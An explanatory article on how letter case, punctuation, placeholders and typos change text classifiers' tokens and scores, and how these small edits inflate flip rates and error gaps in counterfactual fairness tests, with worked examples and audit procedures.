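# How capital letters, punctuation and placeholders flip text classifiers' decisions and distort fairness tests

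## What a text classifier decides and what a fairness test counts

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as toxic or non-toxic. Websites use classifiers to moderate comments, companies to grade customer calls, and social scientists to code hundreds of thousands of tweets. A classifier may make more mistakes on texts about some groups of people than on texts about others. A common way to check is to replace one group's name with another's and count how often the decision changes. But many classifiers also change their decisions when only a capital letter, a comma or a placeholder (such as "@user" in place of a name) is changed. To interpret the count, a tester also needs to know how many decisions such small edits would change by themselves.

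### From a sentence to a class

*Behind the pipeline*, a chapter in an online course by Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, follows the sentence "I hate this so much!" through a small sentiment classifier with two classes, negative and positive. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Here it produces six tokens, five words and the exclamation mark, and adds a marker at each end. It then replaces every token with an integer from a fixed vocabulary, so that "hate" becomes 5223 and the exclamation mark 999. The model receives only these integers, which is why a change of spelling or letter case can matter.

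The model turns the integers into one raw number per class, here 4.17 for negative and −3.35 for positive. To get probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives 0.9995 for negative and 0.0005 for positive. In most fairness tests, a classifier's score is a probability of this kind.

A classifier needs a rule to turn its score into a decision. With two classes, the usual rule is to pick the more probable one, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, but whoever runs the classifier can set a different threshold. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, call a text toxic if its score is at least a threshold c. Their toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would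 treat both as toxic, and a site with a threshold of 0.8 would remove only the first, even though the model and the 0.21 gap between the scores are the same.

How easily a text changes class therefore depends on how far its score is from the threshold. The score of "I hate this so much!", 0.9995, would have to change a lot, while a text at 0.52 needs only a slight change.

### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

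There are two common ways to get a classifier. In the older one, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes for safety filters, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe according to a written policy, and a model learns to reproduce their labels. The policy is never part of the model's input. The model learns whatever distinguishes the two groups, including things nobody meant to teach it. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes one such case in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and early classifiers trained on this data gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

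The newer way is to prompt a general language model with the text, the policy or class definitions, and perhaps a few worked examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes this as constrained text completion, in which the model continues the prompt and the desired continuations are labels from a predefined set. Changing the policy then requires a new prompt but no retraining. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform its own models that take a policy as input, which also need more time and computing power. Many prompted set-ups also return only the label, so an auditor can count decisions but has no scores to compare.

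A prompted model may also return different labels when given the same prompt twice. Language models usually draw each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, but some models don't allow that setting. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, classified tweets with eight commercial language models, two of which, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, run only at temperature 1.

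Even at temperature 0, a language model can classify the same text differently from one run to the next. Computers round their arithmetic, the rounding depends on the order of the operations, and on a graphics processor that order can depend on what else is running. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the resulting variation in four language models and found it significant for tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 or 1. If the label is a single token, texts whose labels have mid-range probabilities are therefore the most likely to get a different class on another run.

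Trained classifiers are steadier when the set-up stays the same. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 of them and found that repeating the same text in an identical setting gave bit-for-bit identical raw scores. At full numerical precision, changing only how many texts the machine processed together flipped no label in 226,104 comparisons. At lower precision, the same change moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. The largest effect came from padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length. In classifiers built on the older language model GPT-2, a different amount of padding changed about one label in five, because it shifted the position the model assigned to every real word. It changed no labels in classifiers built on BERT, which put the filler after the text. An auditor who runs the two halves of a test in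 different batches could therefore get different results without editing any text.

### Swapping one group for another

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the standard example of a failed fairness test. Their ordinary toxicity classifier scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. Changing "gay" to "straight" is an identity swap, an edit that replaces one group's name or term with another's and leaves the rest of the text alone.

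Testers can make such swaps in real comments or in templates, which are sentences with a slot for the group term. Dixon and colleagues wrote templates such as "I am a IDENTITY person, ask me anything" and "I hate all IDENTITY", and filled the slot with many different terms. This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Templates take little effort to write, and the writer decides the correct class of each template only once, for all its versions.

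That last convenience depends on the swap leaving the correct class unchanged, which it often does. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as an exception. Only the first is a familiar insult, so scoring them equally would be a mistake. Prabhakaran and colleagues raise the same concern about names, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get different sentiment scores. Garg and colleagues therefore analyse non-toxic comments separately, reasoning that pairs with different correct classes are rarer there. They concede that this deals with many such cases but not all.

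Their measure is counterfactual token fairness. A classifier satisfies it if swapping one term for another from a chosen list never changes the score by more than some tolerance. They use a gap to measure how far a classifier falls short. A text's gap is the average absolute difference between its score and the scores of its swapped versions, and a dataset's gap is the average over its texts. On short non-toxic forum comments, with 35 identity terms, their ordinary classifier had a gap of 0.140. On non-toxic template sentences, its gap was 0.180.

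The flip rate is a cruder measure, the share of text pairs in which the predicted class differs between the two versions. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, call it the "fairscore" when the edit is demographic. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) applies a counterfactual flip rate to 18 prompted language models that grade real call-centre transcripts.

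The flip rate can miss large score differences because it counts only pairs whose scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Garg and colleagues' classifier scored "Some people are Muslim" at 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" at 0.04. At a threshold of 0.5, both sentences are classified as non-toxic, so the pair doesn't count as a flip despite the 0.42 difference in score.

Unlike these two measures, error rates depend on which decisions were right. The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that the classifier calls toxic, and the false-negative rate is the share of toxic texts that it calls non-toxic. Comparing these rates across groups shows which groups the mistakes affect most. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reports such rates for language models given a hate-speech policy in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labelled 60.9% of the non-hateful posts mentioning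 Africans as hate speech, compared with 13.8% of those mentioning women. These were real posts that differed in more than the group mentioned, so some of the gap could come from their other content. Templates are meant to remove this problem.

The effect of a false positive depends on how people use the classifier. Dixon and colleagues imagine a site that deletes every comment scoring above the threshold. On such a site, a high score for the word "gay" makes it hard to discuss any topic that requires the word. If moderators instead use the scores only to decide what to review first, comments with the word might be published sooner than the rest.

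To reduce many group rates to one number, Dixon and colleagues take the false-positive equality difference. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, restate it as

Σ |FPR − FPRᵢ|

where the sum runs over all identity terms i, FPR is the false-positive rate on all the test sentences together, and FPRᵢ is the rate on the sentences with term i. The false-negative equality difference is the same sum with false-negative rates. Both are zero when every term has the same error rate. Because they are sums and not averages, they tend to grow with the length of the list, and two audits with different lists of terms are not comparable on them. They also require a threshold before anything can be computed. Dixon and colleagues used the one at which the two kinds of error were equally frequent on ordinary comments.

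### The measures on one table

Here is a constructed example, with six templates, two terms and a threshold of 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Template | Correct class | Score with "gay" | Score with "straight" | Difference | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My neighbours are IDENTITY. | non-toxic | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.21 | yes |
| My brother is IDENTITY. | non-toxic | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 | yes |
| A IDENTITY couple moved in. | non-toxic | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | no |
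| The IDENTITY teacher was late. | non-toxic | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.09 | yes |
| I hate all IDENTITY people. | toxic | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 | no |
| IDENTITY people are gross. | toxic | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.34 | yes |

The differences add up to 0.96, so the counterfactual token fairness gap is 0.96 / 6 = 0.16. Four of the six pairs change class, so the flip rate is 67%.

The false-positive rate uses only the four non-toxic templates. The classifier wrongly flags two of the four with "gay" (0.50), one of the four with "straight" (0.25), and three of eight overall (0.375). The false-positive equality difference is |0.375 − 0.50| + |0.375 − 0.25| = 0.25. Three of these four templates flipped, but the teacher sentence flipped in the opposite direction from the other two and cancelled one of them. The false-negative rate uses the two toxic templates. The classifier misses neither with "gay" (0), one of the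 two with "straight" (0.50), and one of four overall (0.25), so the false-negative equality difference is |0.25 − 0| + |0.25 − 0.50| = 0.50.

Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves the gap at 0.16, because the gap does not depend on the threshold. The flip rate drops to one in six, and the false-positive equality difference drops to zero because no non-toxic sentence scores that high. The false-negative difference does not change. An auditor could truthfully report the figures from either threshold for the same classifier.

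The gap and the flip rate in the table do not by themselves show that the classifier treats the two groups differently. A classifier that reacts to any edit could produce the same numbers if the second column of scores came from sentences that still contained "gay" but had an added comma or a reworded phrase. The error rates are also unreliable with so few sentences. If "My brother is gay" had scored 0.49 instead of 0.55, both groups would have had a false-positive rate of 0.25 and the equality difference would have been zero. Real audits can have samples this small. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, one group had four non-hateful posts, so a single changed decision moves its false-positive rate by 25 percentage points.

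*Belief-Sim* (2026), which counts flips after demographic edits to prompts, warns that flips can reflect things other than stereotyping and that a low flip rate does not guarantee fairness.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the missing comparison can matter. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 multiple-choice questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases, which on its own would look like an effect of gender. When they kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed its answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

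## Why a capital letter, a comma or a placeholder can change the decision

DeepSeek-R1 changed some answers after a paraphrase. Even capitalizing a letter, which leaves every word in place and which many readers would not notice, can change the integers that a classifier receives instead of text.

### How case changes the tokens

A tokenizer usually has a single vocabulary entry for a common spelling and splits a rare one into pieces. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, compared how different language models split the same word:

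| Tokenizer | running | RUNNING | RuNnInG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | running | RUN + NING | Ru + N + n + In + G |
| Gemma 2 | running | RUNNING | Ru + N + n + In + G |
| Mistral | running | R + UN + NING | Ru + N + n + In + G |

Gemma 2's vocabulary includes the upper-case form, so each form becomes a single token, but the two tokens are different. Longer words break into more tokens, and Llama 3 splits "UNBELIEVABLY" into six. Across whole benchmark questions, upper case increased Qwen2.5-7B's token count by 7.7%, while lower case barely changed it.

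The model represents each vocabulary entry as a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, which training adjusts. Powalski and Stanisławek (2020) point out in *UniCase* that RoBERTa, a model on which many trained classifiers are built, has separate entries for "other", "Other" and "OTHER". Nothing in its design links the three, so it can learn that they mean nearly the same thing only from their appearing in similar contexts, and "OTHER" appears less often. For longer words in capitals, the model also has to put the meaning together from fragments. RoBERTa has one token for "acknowledgement" but splits "ACKNOWLEDGEMENT" into six, one of which, LED, has an unrelated meaning as a kind of lamp: AC, KN, OW, LED, G and EMENT.

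Training on labelled examples adds more associations. If most all-caps comments in a training set are toxic, a classifier can learn to treat upper-case tokens as a sign of toxicity, much as Dixon and colleagues' early classifiers did with the word "gay".

A comma can have similar effects, because it adds a token and can change how the tokenizer splits the text around it. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates small text edits, can detach punctuation from words to change the tokens at clause boundaries. An added comma also moves every later word by one position. Kasa and colleagues' padding experiments showed that a shift in position can be enough to change labels in classifiers built on GPT-2, though padding can move words much further than a comma does.

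Zhu and Jurgens (2021), in *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, measured how such edits change a model's representation of a text. They trained a version of RoBERTa to judge whether two texts have the same author. The model represents each text as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers made the same edit to 1,000 texts and compared the directions in which the points moved. A score of 1 means that all the points moved in the same direction, and 0 means that they had no common direction. For Amazon reviews, the score was 0.68 for lowercasing the text, 0.57 for replacing full stops with "!!!!", and 0.03 for replacing random words.

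Style is useful to a model that has to recognise authors, but a toxicity classifier may rely on it less. If the classifier does rely on style, a stylistic edit will push many texts towards the same label, and most of the resulting flips could go in that direction instead of cancelling out.

### From a new score to a new class

Here is a constructed example with invented numbers. For a toxicity classifier with two classes, the conversion from raw numbers to a probability simplifies to

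score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the raw number for toxic minus the raw number for non-toxic. Suppose the classifier has learned a weak association between toxic comments and a lower-case first letter, so that removing the opening capital adds 0.3 to d in every text.

| Comment | d with capital | Score | d without capital | Score | Flip at threshold 0.5 | Flip at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
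| Thanks, that fixed it. | −3.00 | 0.047 | −2.70 | 0.063 | no | no |
| You people never read the rules. | −0.10 | 0.475 | 0.20 | 0.550 | yes | no |
| You are all clueless. | 1.20 | 0.769 | 1.50 | 0.818 | no | yes |

The edit changes d by the same amount each time, but the score moves by 0.016, 0.075 and 0.049 because the curve is steepest around 0.5. Only the second comment is close enough to a threshold of 0.5 to flip. If a site raises its threshold to 0.8, the edit no longer flips the second comment but can flip the third. Moving a threshold therefore changes which texts are unstable, and it reduces their number only if fewer texts score near the new threshold.

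The same thing can happen in a prompted language model, where the scores are the probabilities of the label tokens.

### Models that put their input in lower case

Uncased models convert all text to lower case before they tokenize it, so "You" and "you" become the same integer and a change of case cannot change the score. Cased models keep the difference. BERT's makers released both kinds, but Lionis, Ju and colleagues (2026) note in *To Case or Not to Case* that the most recent language models come only in cased versions. Even if an older classifier ignored capitals, an auditor can't assume that its replacement does.

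The operator of a cased model can still lower-case the text first. Lionis and colleagues tested this on search systems, scoring each by how near the top of the results the first relevant passage appeared. The system built on uncased BERT scored 35.8 and the one built on cased BERT scored 31.7. Lower-casing the text raised the cased system's score to 35.5, and the system almost stopped using its capitalised vocabulary entries. The dataset's queries had no capitals, so without this step the cased system had to match "apple" in a query with "Apple" in a passage. This kind of search depends more directly on matching vocabulary entries than classification does, so the gap between cased and uncased models could be smaller in a classifier.

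A tokenizer can also keep or discard features of the text other than case. Zhu and Jurgens trained small authorship models that differed only in their tokenizers. Accuracy was 67.1% with BERT's uncased tokenizer, 67.2% with its cased one and 73.1% with RoBERTa's. They attribute the difference to the fact that BERT's tokenizer cleans up the text before splitting it, while RoBERTa's works on the raw text and keeps more variation in spelling and spacing.

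Developers often add cleaning steps of their own. *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (2024) describes a system that removes all punctuation before classification, so adding a comma to a tweet cannot change the system's decision. When *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) switched off its cleaning step, which normalises tweets, almost all the systems it compared got worse. The largest losses, up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, were in systems that look words up in a sentiment dictionary. An audit should therefore clean its test sentences the same way as live text, because otherwise it can miss flips that users would see or find flips that they wouldn't.

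### What changes of case do to accuracy

Powalski and Stanisławek measured how letter case affects a trained classifier's scores. They trained a RoBERTa model from scratch on web text and then trained it further on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding. The average score across the tasks was 82.87 with the text in its original case, 82.31 with the text all in lower case and 77.19 with the text all in upper case.

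The damage varied greatly between tasks. Upper case reduced the score from 57.92 to 39.24 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, from 94.04 to 89.11 for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and from 88.14 to 86.90 for spotting duplicate questions.

The researchers' own model, UniCase, stores a word and its case separately. All forms of "other" share one embedding, and the model adds a second embedding for the case. UniCase averaged 83.29 on text in its original case and 83.07 on the same text in upper case, so capitalizing the text removed little information that the tasks required. RoBERTa did worse because of how it represented the capitals. The researchers suspect that it split upper-case words into too many pieces and had seen too little upper-case text in its original training data.

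This experiment may understate the effect of capital letters in an audit. The researchers also put the training examples for each task in upper case, which gave RoBERTa a chance to adapt. A classifier that learned its task from ordinary text hasn't had a chance to adapt when it receives a comment in capitals.

Dillitzer and colleagues gave nine open language models, without retraining them, benchmark questions in 15 patterns of case. Seven of the models answer directly, and changing the case of the whole text had little effect on these. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, upper case, lower case and title case changed no model's accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the largest change was 6 points. That is seven questions, because the scores move in steps of 0.85 points, which implies a sample of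 about 117.

Changing the case of one part of the text had much larger effects. When the correct answer was in upper case and everything else in lower case, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 29.6% to 44.4%. This shows how strongly emphasis can pull the model towards an option, but it is not a way to improve a model, since someone has to know the correct answer to capitalise it. When the correct answer was in alternating case, like "RuNnInG", and the rest in lower case, the same model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 72.6% to 41.9%.

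In another test, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B 500 neutral sentences and prompted it to identify the word that had received its main focus. Its answer matched a word they had chosen in advance 12.6% of the time with ordinary case, and 93.0% of the time when only that word was in capitals.

The paper explains these results by attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. Capitals increased the attention on a word even in sentences where the number of tokens stayed the same, so splitting words into more tokens can't fully explain the effect. The paper says that the token IDs also stayed the same, but identical IDs would have given identical results. A different single token, like Gemma 2's "RUNNING", may be enough to cause the increase.

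Asking a model whether a comment is "TOXIC or non-toxic" could therefore favour the first label. The experiments used exam questions rather than class labels, so the size of such an effect is unknown. A fairness test can also introduce emphasis by accident, because replacing "gay" with "Muslim" adds a capital letter.

The paper also reports that case hardly affects models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The evidence for this is weak because two of these models scored so low with ordinary text that their accuracy couldn't fall much further. Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered 3.7% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly and gpt-oss-20B 0.3%, far less than guessing would achieve, so the scoring probably failed to pick up their answers.

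The attention figures have a similar problem. Putting the correct answer in alternating case raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's attention to it from 0.006 to 0.010 on ARC-Challenge. The absolute change is small, but it is proportionally about as large as the rise from 0.061 to 0.104 in Qwen2.5-7B, which answers directly.

Lower-casing seems to have little effect on some classifiers' accuracy, but it may still change their decisions. *Oldies but Goldies* (2025) compared six classification methods on Romanian texts, using short runs of characters as input, and found that lower-casing changed accuracy by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. If, out of every 100 decisions, an edit makes five right ones wrong and five wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 10%.

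### The case of the answer label

Case can also matter in the output. To get scores from a prompted language model, an auditor can read the probability the model assigns to each label as its next token. This works only if the auditor spells and capitalizes the labels as they would appear in the model's output.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) ran into this problem in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, which studies how models respond when a text and an image support different answers. They were scoring the probability of "no", but Google's open model Gemma 3 would write "No" and give "no" very little probability.

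Reading labels with different capitalisation can reverse a decision. Suppose a model has to say whether a comment is toxic, and gives probabilities of about 0.70 to "No", 0.30 to "Yes", 0.00000002 to "no" and 0.00000003 to "yes". An auditor who reads the capitalised labels would classify the comment as non-toxic, with a probability of 70%. An auditor who reads the lower-case labels, which the model would almost never use, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 would classify it as toxic, with a probability of 60%.

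Barua and colleagues solved the problem by starting the model's reply with "The answer is", after which a lower-case word is natural. In a check on 90 examples with many different pairs of answers, this raised the two answers' median combined probability at the first token where they differed from 0.00000003 to 0.595. An auditor can make the same check by adding up the probabilities of all the labels. If the total is tiny, the spelling of the labels may be affecting the scores more than the text being classified.

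Even with well-chosen labels, these scores don't always predict what a model would answer if it could reason first. When the researchers let four models reason before picking one of the two answers, the pick matched the higher-scoring answer 75% to 82% of the time, excluding cases where the pick depended on the order of the options.

### Placeholders and real names

Tweet datasets often replace user names and links with placeholders for privacy, but the wording of the placeholders varies. The data in *Bidirectional Recurrent Models for Offensive Tweet Classification* (2019) has "@USER" for every user name, while *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* uses "MENTION".

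A model trained on one of these placeholders learns associations for it. If tweets that mention someone were more often abusive in the training data, "@USER" will raise the toxicity score by itself. On live tweets, the same model gets real user names, which the tokenizer may split into unfamiliar pieces without that association. A model trained on real user names gets unfamiliar input when an auditor replaces them with "@USER". A model trained on "@USER" may treat "MENTION" as an ordinary English word in capitals.

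In *Predictive Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection on Twitter*, Kshirsagar, Cukuvac and colleagues (2018) compared four ways of preparing tweets. They measured validation loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are closer to the correct labels on texts outside the training set. The average loss was 0.32 when they kept case and names, 0.40 when they converted the text to lower case, 0.46 when they replaced user names and other entities with placeholders, and 0.47 when they made both changes.

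Keeping the user names helped, but this may have been because the model relied on them instead of the content, as it seemed to do in some false positives. The tweets in one of the datasets were also collected partly by searching for particular users whose names were a sign of abuse. In such data a name can predict the label very well, but relying on it for other tweets may be useless or unfair to the person who has that name.

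When an organisation removes personal details from a text before sending it to a prompted model, the model receives placeholders instead. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on general benchmarks with replacements such as "<LOC>-1" for "London". The effect varied considerably between benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, all five did as well as they had with the original text, or better.

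In *Simpler becomes Harder*, Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024) compared English news sentences with versions simplified by language experts and counted how often a classifier gave the two versions different classes. They then replaced the names of people, places, organisations, nationalities and other entities with "NAME" in both versions and counted again. With the placeholders, the fake-news and emotion classifiers changed their predictions between versions less often, while the topic classifier changed them more often.

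Two opposite effects could explain this. Simplified sentences sometimes leave out a name or replace it with a general term, so masking names removes a difference between the versions. But masking also removes evidence of the topic. "Serena Williams won again in Melbourne" is clearly about sport, while "NAME won again in NAME" could be about an election or a court case. The researchers suspect that this ambiguity caused the increase for topics. A more ambiguous text tends to score closer to the threshold, where any other edit flips the decision more easily.

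These rates compare original sentences with simplified ones, so they don't measure how often inserting "NAME" changes a decision. That would require comparing each sentence with its own masked version. The rates do suggest that masking names to get a neutral baseline may also make the classifier less certain.

Some developers try to keep group terms out of training data so that a classifier doesn't learn that a word like "gay" signals toxicity. Bikkanur and Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, trained a new BERT classifier on an "identity-free" version of their toxicity data. But if a training set contains no group terms, or only a stand-in such as "XYZ", the classifier has no labelled examples of how to treat the real words. Its response to them depends on what the underlying model learned from general text, which can differ between groups.

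The operator could also replace listed group terms with a placeholder in every incoming text. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" would then both become "Some people are XYZ", so swapping one listed term for another could never change the decision. A fairness test using only those terms would find no flips, even if the classifier treated slang or new terms for the same groups very differently.

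### When the form carries meaning

A flip is a mistake only if the correct class stays the same, and even a small edit can change the correct class. Lionis and colleagues give the example of "Apple", the company, and "apple", the fruit. For a classifier that looks for hostility towards countries, "I hate US" and "I hate us" may belong in different classes. An uncased model receives the same input for both, so if the correct classes differ, it must get one wrong, yet a test that only counts flips would rate it as stable.

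Punctuation can also change a sentence's meaning. Adding a comma to "Stop hating women" gives "Stop hating, women", which criticizes women instead of defending them. Quotation marks can make a sentence ironic, so a sentiment classifier that labels "Thanks for the help" positive and "Thanks for the 'help'" negative is probably right both times.

It is harder to decide whether writing in capitals should affect a classifier's decision. Kshirsagar and colleagues believe that it is a useful signal for detecting hate speech, and their model's loss rose from 0.32 to 0.40 when they lower-cased the text. But lower-casing also hides acronyms, names and the beginnings of sentences, so shouting may account for only part of the rise. The answer also depends on the classes. "LEAVE ME ALONE" sounds angrier than "leave me alone", so an emotion classifier could reasonably move it from neutral to anger. A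 topic classifier should treat the two the same, because shouting doesn't change the topic. For a toxicity classifier, it depends on whether the policy treats shouting as abuse.

A placeholder can remove information that a class depends on. *Bidirectional Recurrent Models for Offensive Tweet Classification* gives the example "Hey @LIRR, you are disgusting". @LIRR is the Long Island Rail Road, so the tweet insults an organisation, and part of the classifiers' task was to identify the target. When "@USER" replaces "@LIRR", the tweet reads most naturally as an insult to a person.

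## Choosing harmless edits and counting the flips

Before comparing groups, an auditor measures how unstable a classifier is by editing a sample of texts in ways that should not change the correct class, running the classifier on both versions, and counting how often its decision flips.

This method comes from software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced CheckList, a set of tests for language software. In CheckList's invariance test, the tester edits a text without changing its correct label, and the model fails if its prediction changes. Because the test only compares two predictions, the tester doesn't need labeled texts or access to the model's internals.

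The researchers ran invariance tests on tweets to airlines, using three commercial sentiment services and two classifiers trained on film reviews. These were the failure rates in percent:

| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random user name or link | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
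| Replace a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |

The commercial results date from November 2019, so they are too old to rate those services today. But in four of the five systems, a meaningless user name or link changed more predictions than a different person's name did. Someone who had tested only names could have mistaken Amazon's 9.1% for a reaction to who the person was.

### Seven edits to start with

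These edits cover the most common changes to the surface form of short texts. The examples start from the sentence "Ask @maria_k, she fixed it for Tom."

| Edit | Result | When to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| All lower case | ask @maria_k, she fixed it for tom. | Case separates two words, such as "US" and "us" |
| All capitals | ASK @MARIA_K, SHE FIXED IT FOR TOM. | The policy treats shouting as abuse |
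| First letter only | ask @maria_k, she fixed it for Tom. | The text starts with a name, an acronym or a user name |
| Final full stop added or removed | Ask @maria_k, she fixed it for Tom | The text ends with a question or exclamation mark |
| One doubled space | The same text with two spaces after "she" | The text is a single word |
| One typo | Ask @maria_k, she fxied it for Tom. | The typo makes another word, such as "form" for "from" |
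| Placeholder swap | Ask @user, she fixed it for Tom. | The class depends on who the user is |

The auditor should apply each edit alone to the original text, because after two edits the auditor can't tell which one caused a flip. The order of edits can matter too. *perturber*, the editing service, turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld" if it capitalises the words before joining them, but not if it joins them first. It applies one edit per call and takes a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so that a second auditor can reproduce the edited texts. Auditors also need a shared definition of each edit, because flip rates would not be comparable if "typo" meant two swapped letters in one audit and a missing letter in another.

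The auditor then puts both versions through the same cleaning steps as live text and compares the tokens. A useful measure is the number of token replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other. If the number is zero, the edit never reached the model, as happens when an uncased model receives a change of case. A flip rate of zero then doesn't show how the model handles edits that do reach it. The total token count is a poor substitute for this measure. In one of perturber's examples, replacing "of" with "off" left the count at 20 tokens but changed the model's answer.

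The auditor should also run the unedited texts twice. The flip rate between the two runs is the re-run floor, and the flip rate after a harmless edit is the edit floor. If a prompted model has a re-run floor of 3% and its decisions flip on 4% of texts after a full stop is removed, the edit may have caused few of those flips.

### A worked count with 500 texts

Suppose an auditor draws 500 short comments at random from those that a toxicity classifier handles, and the site's policy doesn't treat shouting as abuse. The numbers here are invented. Two runs on the unedited comments produce no flips. The edits then give these results:

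| Edit | Texts edited | Median tokens changed | Flips to toxic | Flips to non-toxic | Flip rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 460 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 5.0% | 3.4–7.4% |
| All capitals | 500 | 14 | 31 | 9 | 8.0% | 5.9–10.7% |
| First letter only | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.7–3.2% |
| Final full stop | 430 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.9% | 0.9–3.6% |
| One doubled space | 500 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.4–2.3% |
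| One typo | 500 | 2 | 5 | 13 | 3.6% | 2.3–5.6% |
| Placeholder swap | 120 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 7.5% | 4.0–13.6% |

Each rate is the number of flips divided by the number of texts the edit changed. Only 120 comments contained a user name, so the placeholder swap's nine flips are divided by 120, which gives 7.5%. Dividing them by 500 would give 1.8% and make the swap look about as harmless as removing a full stop.

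The interval shows how far the rate could be from the one the auditor would get with an unlimited supply of similar comments. Wilson's formula is a good choice because it still works when flips are rare. With n texts, a flip rate of p and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For all capitals, n is 500 and p is 40/500 = 0.08. The first two terms add up to 0.0838, the part after the ± sign is 0.0241, and the divisor is 1.0077. The interval therefore runs from 0.059 to 0.107.

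Finding no flips doesn't prove the rate is zero. For the two identical runs, the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0.8%. With only 100 comments, the interval would have been 0 to 3.7%.

The formula assumes that the texts are independent. If the auditor had filled ten templates with 50 names each, the 500 sentences would behave more like a sample of ten, and the interval would be much too narrow.

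The two columns of flips are worth keeping separate because edits can move decisions in opposite directions. In this example, a typo mostly moves comments to non-toxic, perhaps because it breaks up the insults the classifier recognises, while capitals mostly move them to toxic. An average over all seven edits would hide this difference and would also depend on which edits the auditor included.

### Rewording does more damage than stray commas

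*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested many kinds of edit on the same tasks. It covered three trained classifiers (BERT, GPT-2 and T5) and five prompted language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1), none of which is still current. GPT-4o wrote most of the edited texts, about 100 for each kind of edit in each task.

The capitalisation edits were smaller than those listed above. They changed a word or two, for example to "battlefield 3", "MICHAEL Phelps" or "The pRoFeSsOr". The punctuation edits added a mark ("not exactly, the bees knees"), changed one, or removed the space between two words ("littlemovie").

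The researchers counted how often a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For a task with two classes, this is the same as the flip rate as long as the correct class doesn't change. Three of their tasks had two classes. The models judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, whether the last line of a dialogue contradicted an earlier one, and which of two people a pronoun referred to. The table gives the percentage of items that changed, averaged over the eight models:

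| Edit | Film reviews | Contradictions | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 2.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| Punctuation | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Spelling | 2.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Active to passive voice | 6.8 | 6.6 | 26.2 |
| Casual style | 5.5 | 7.2 | 15.8 |
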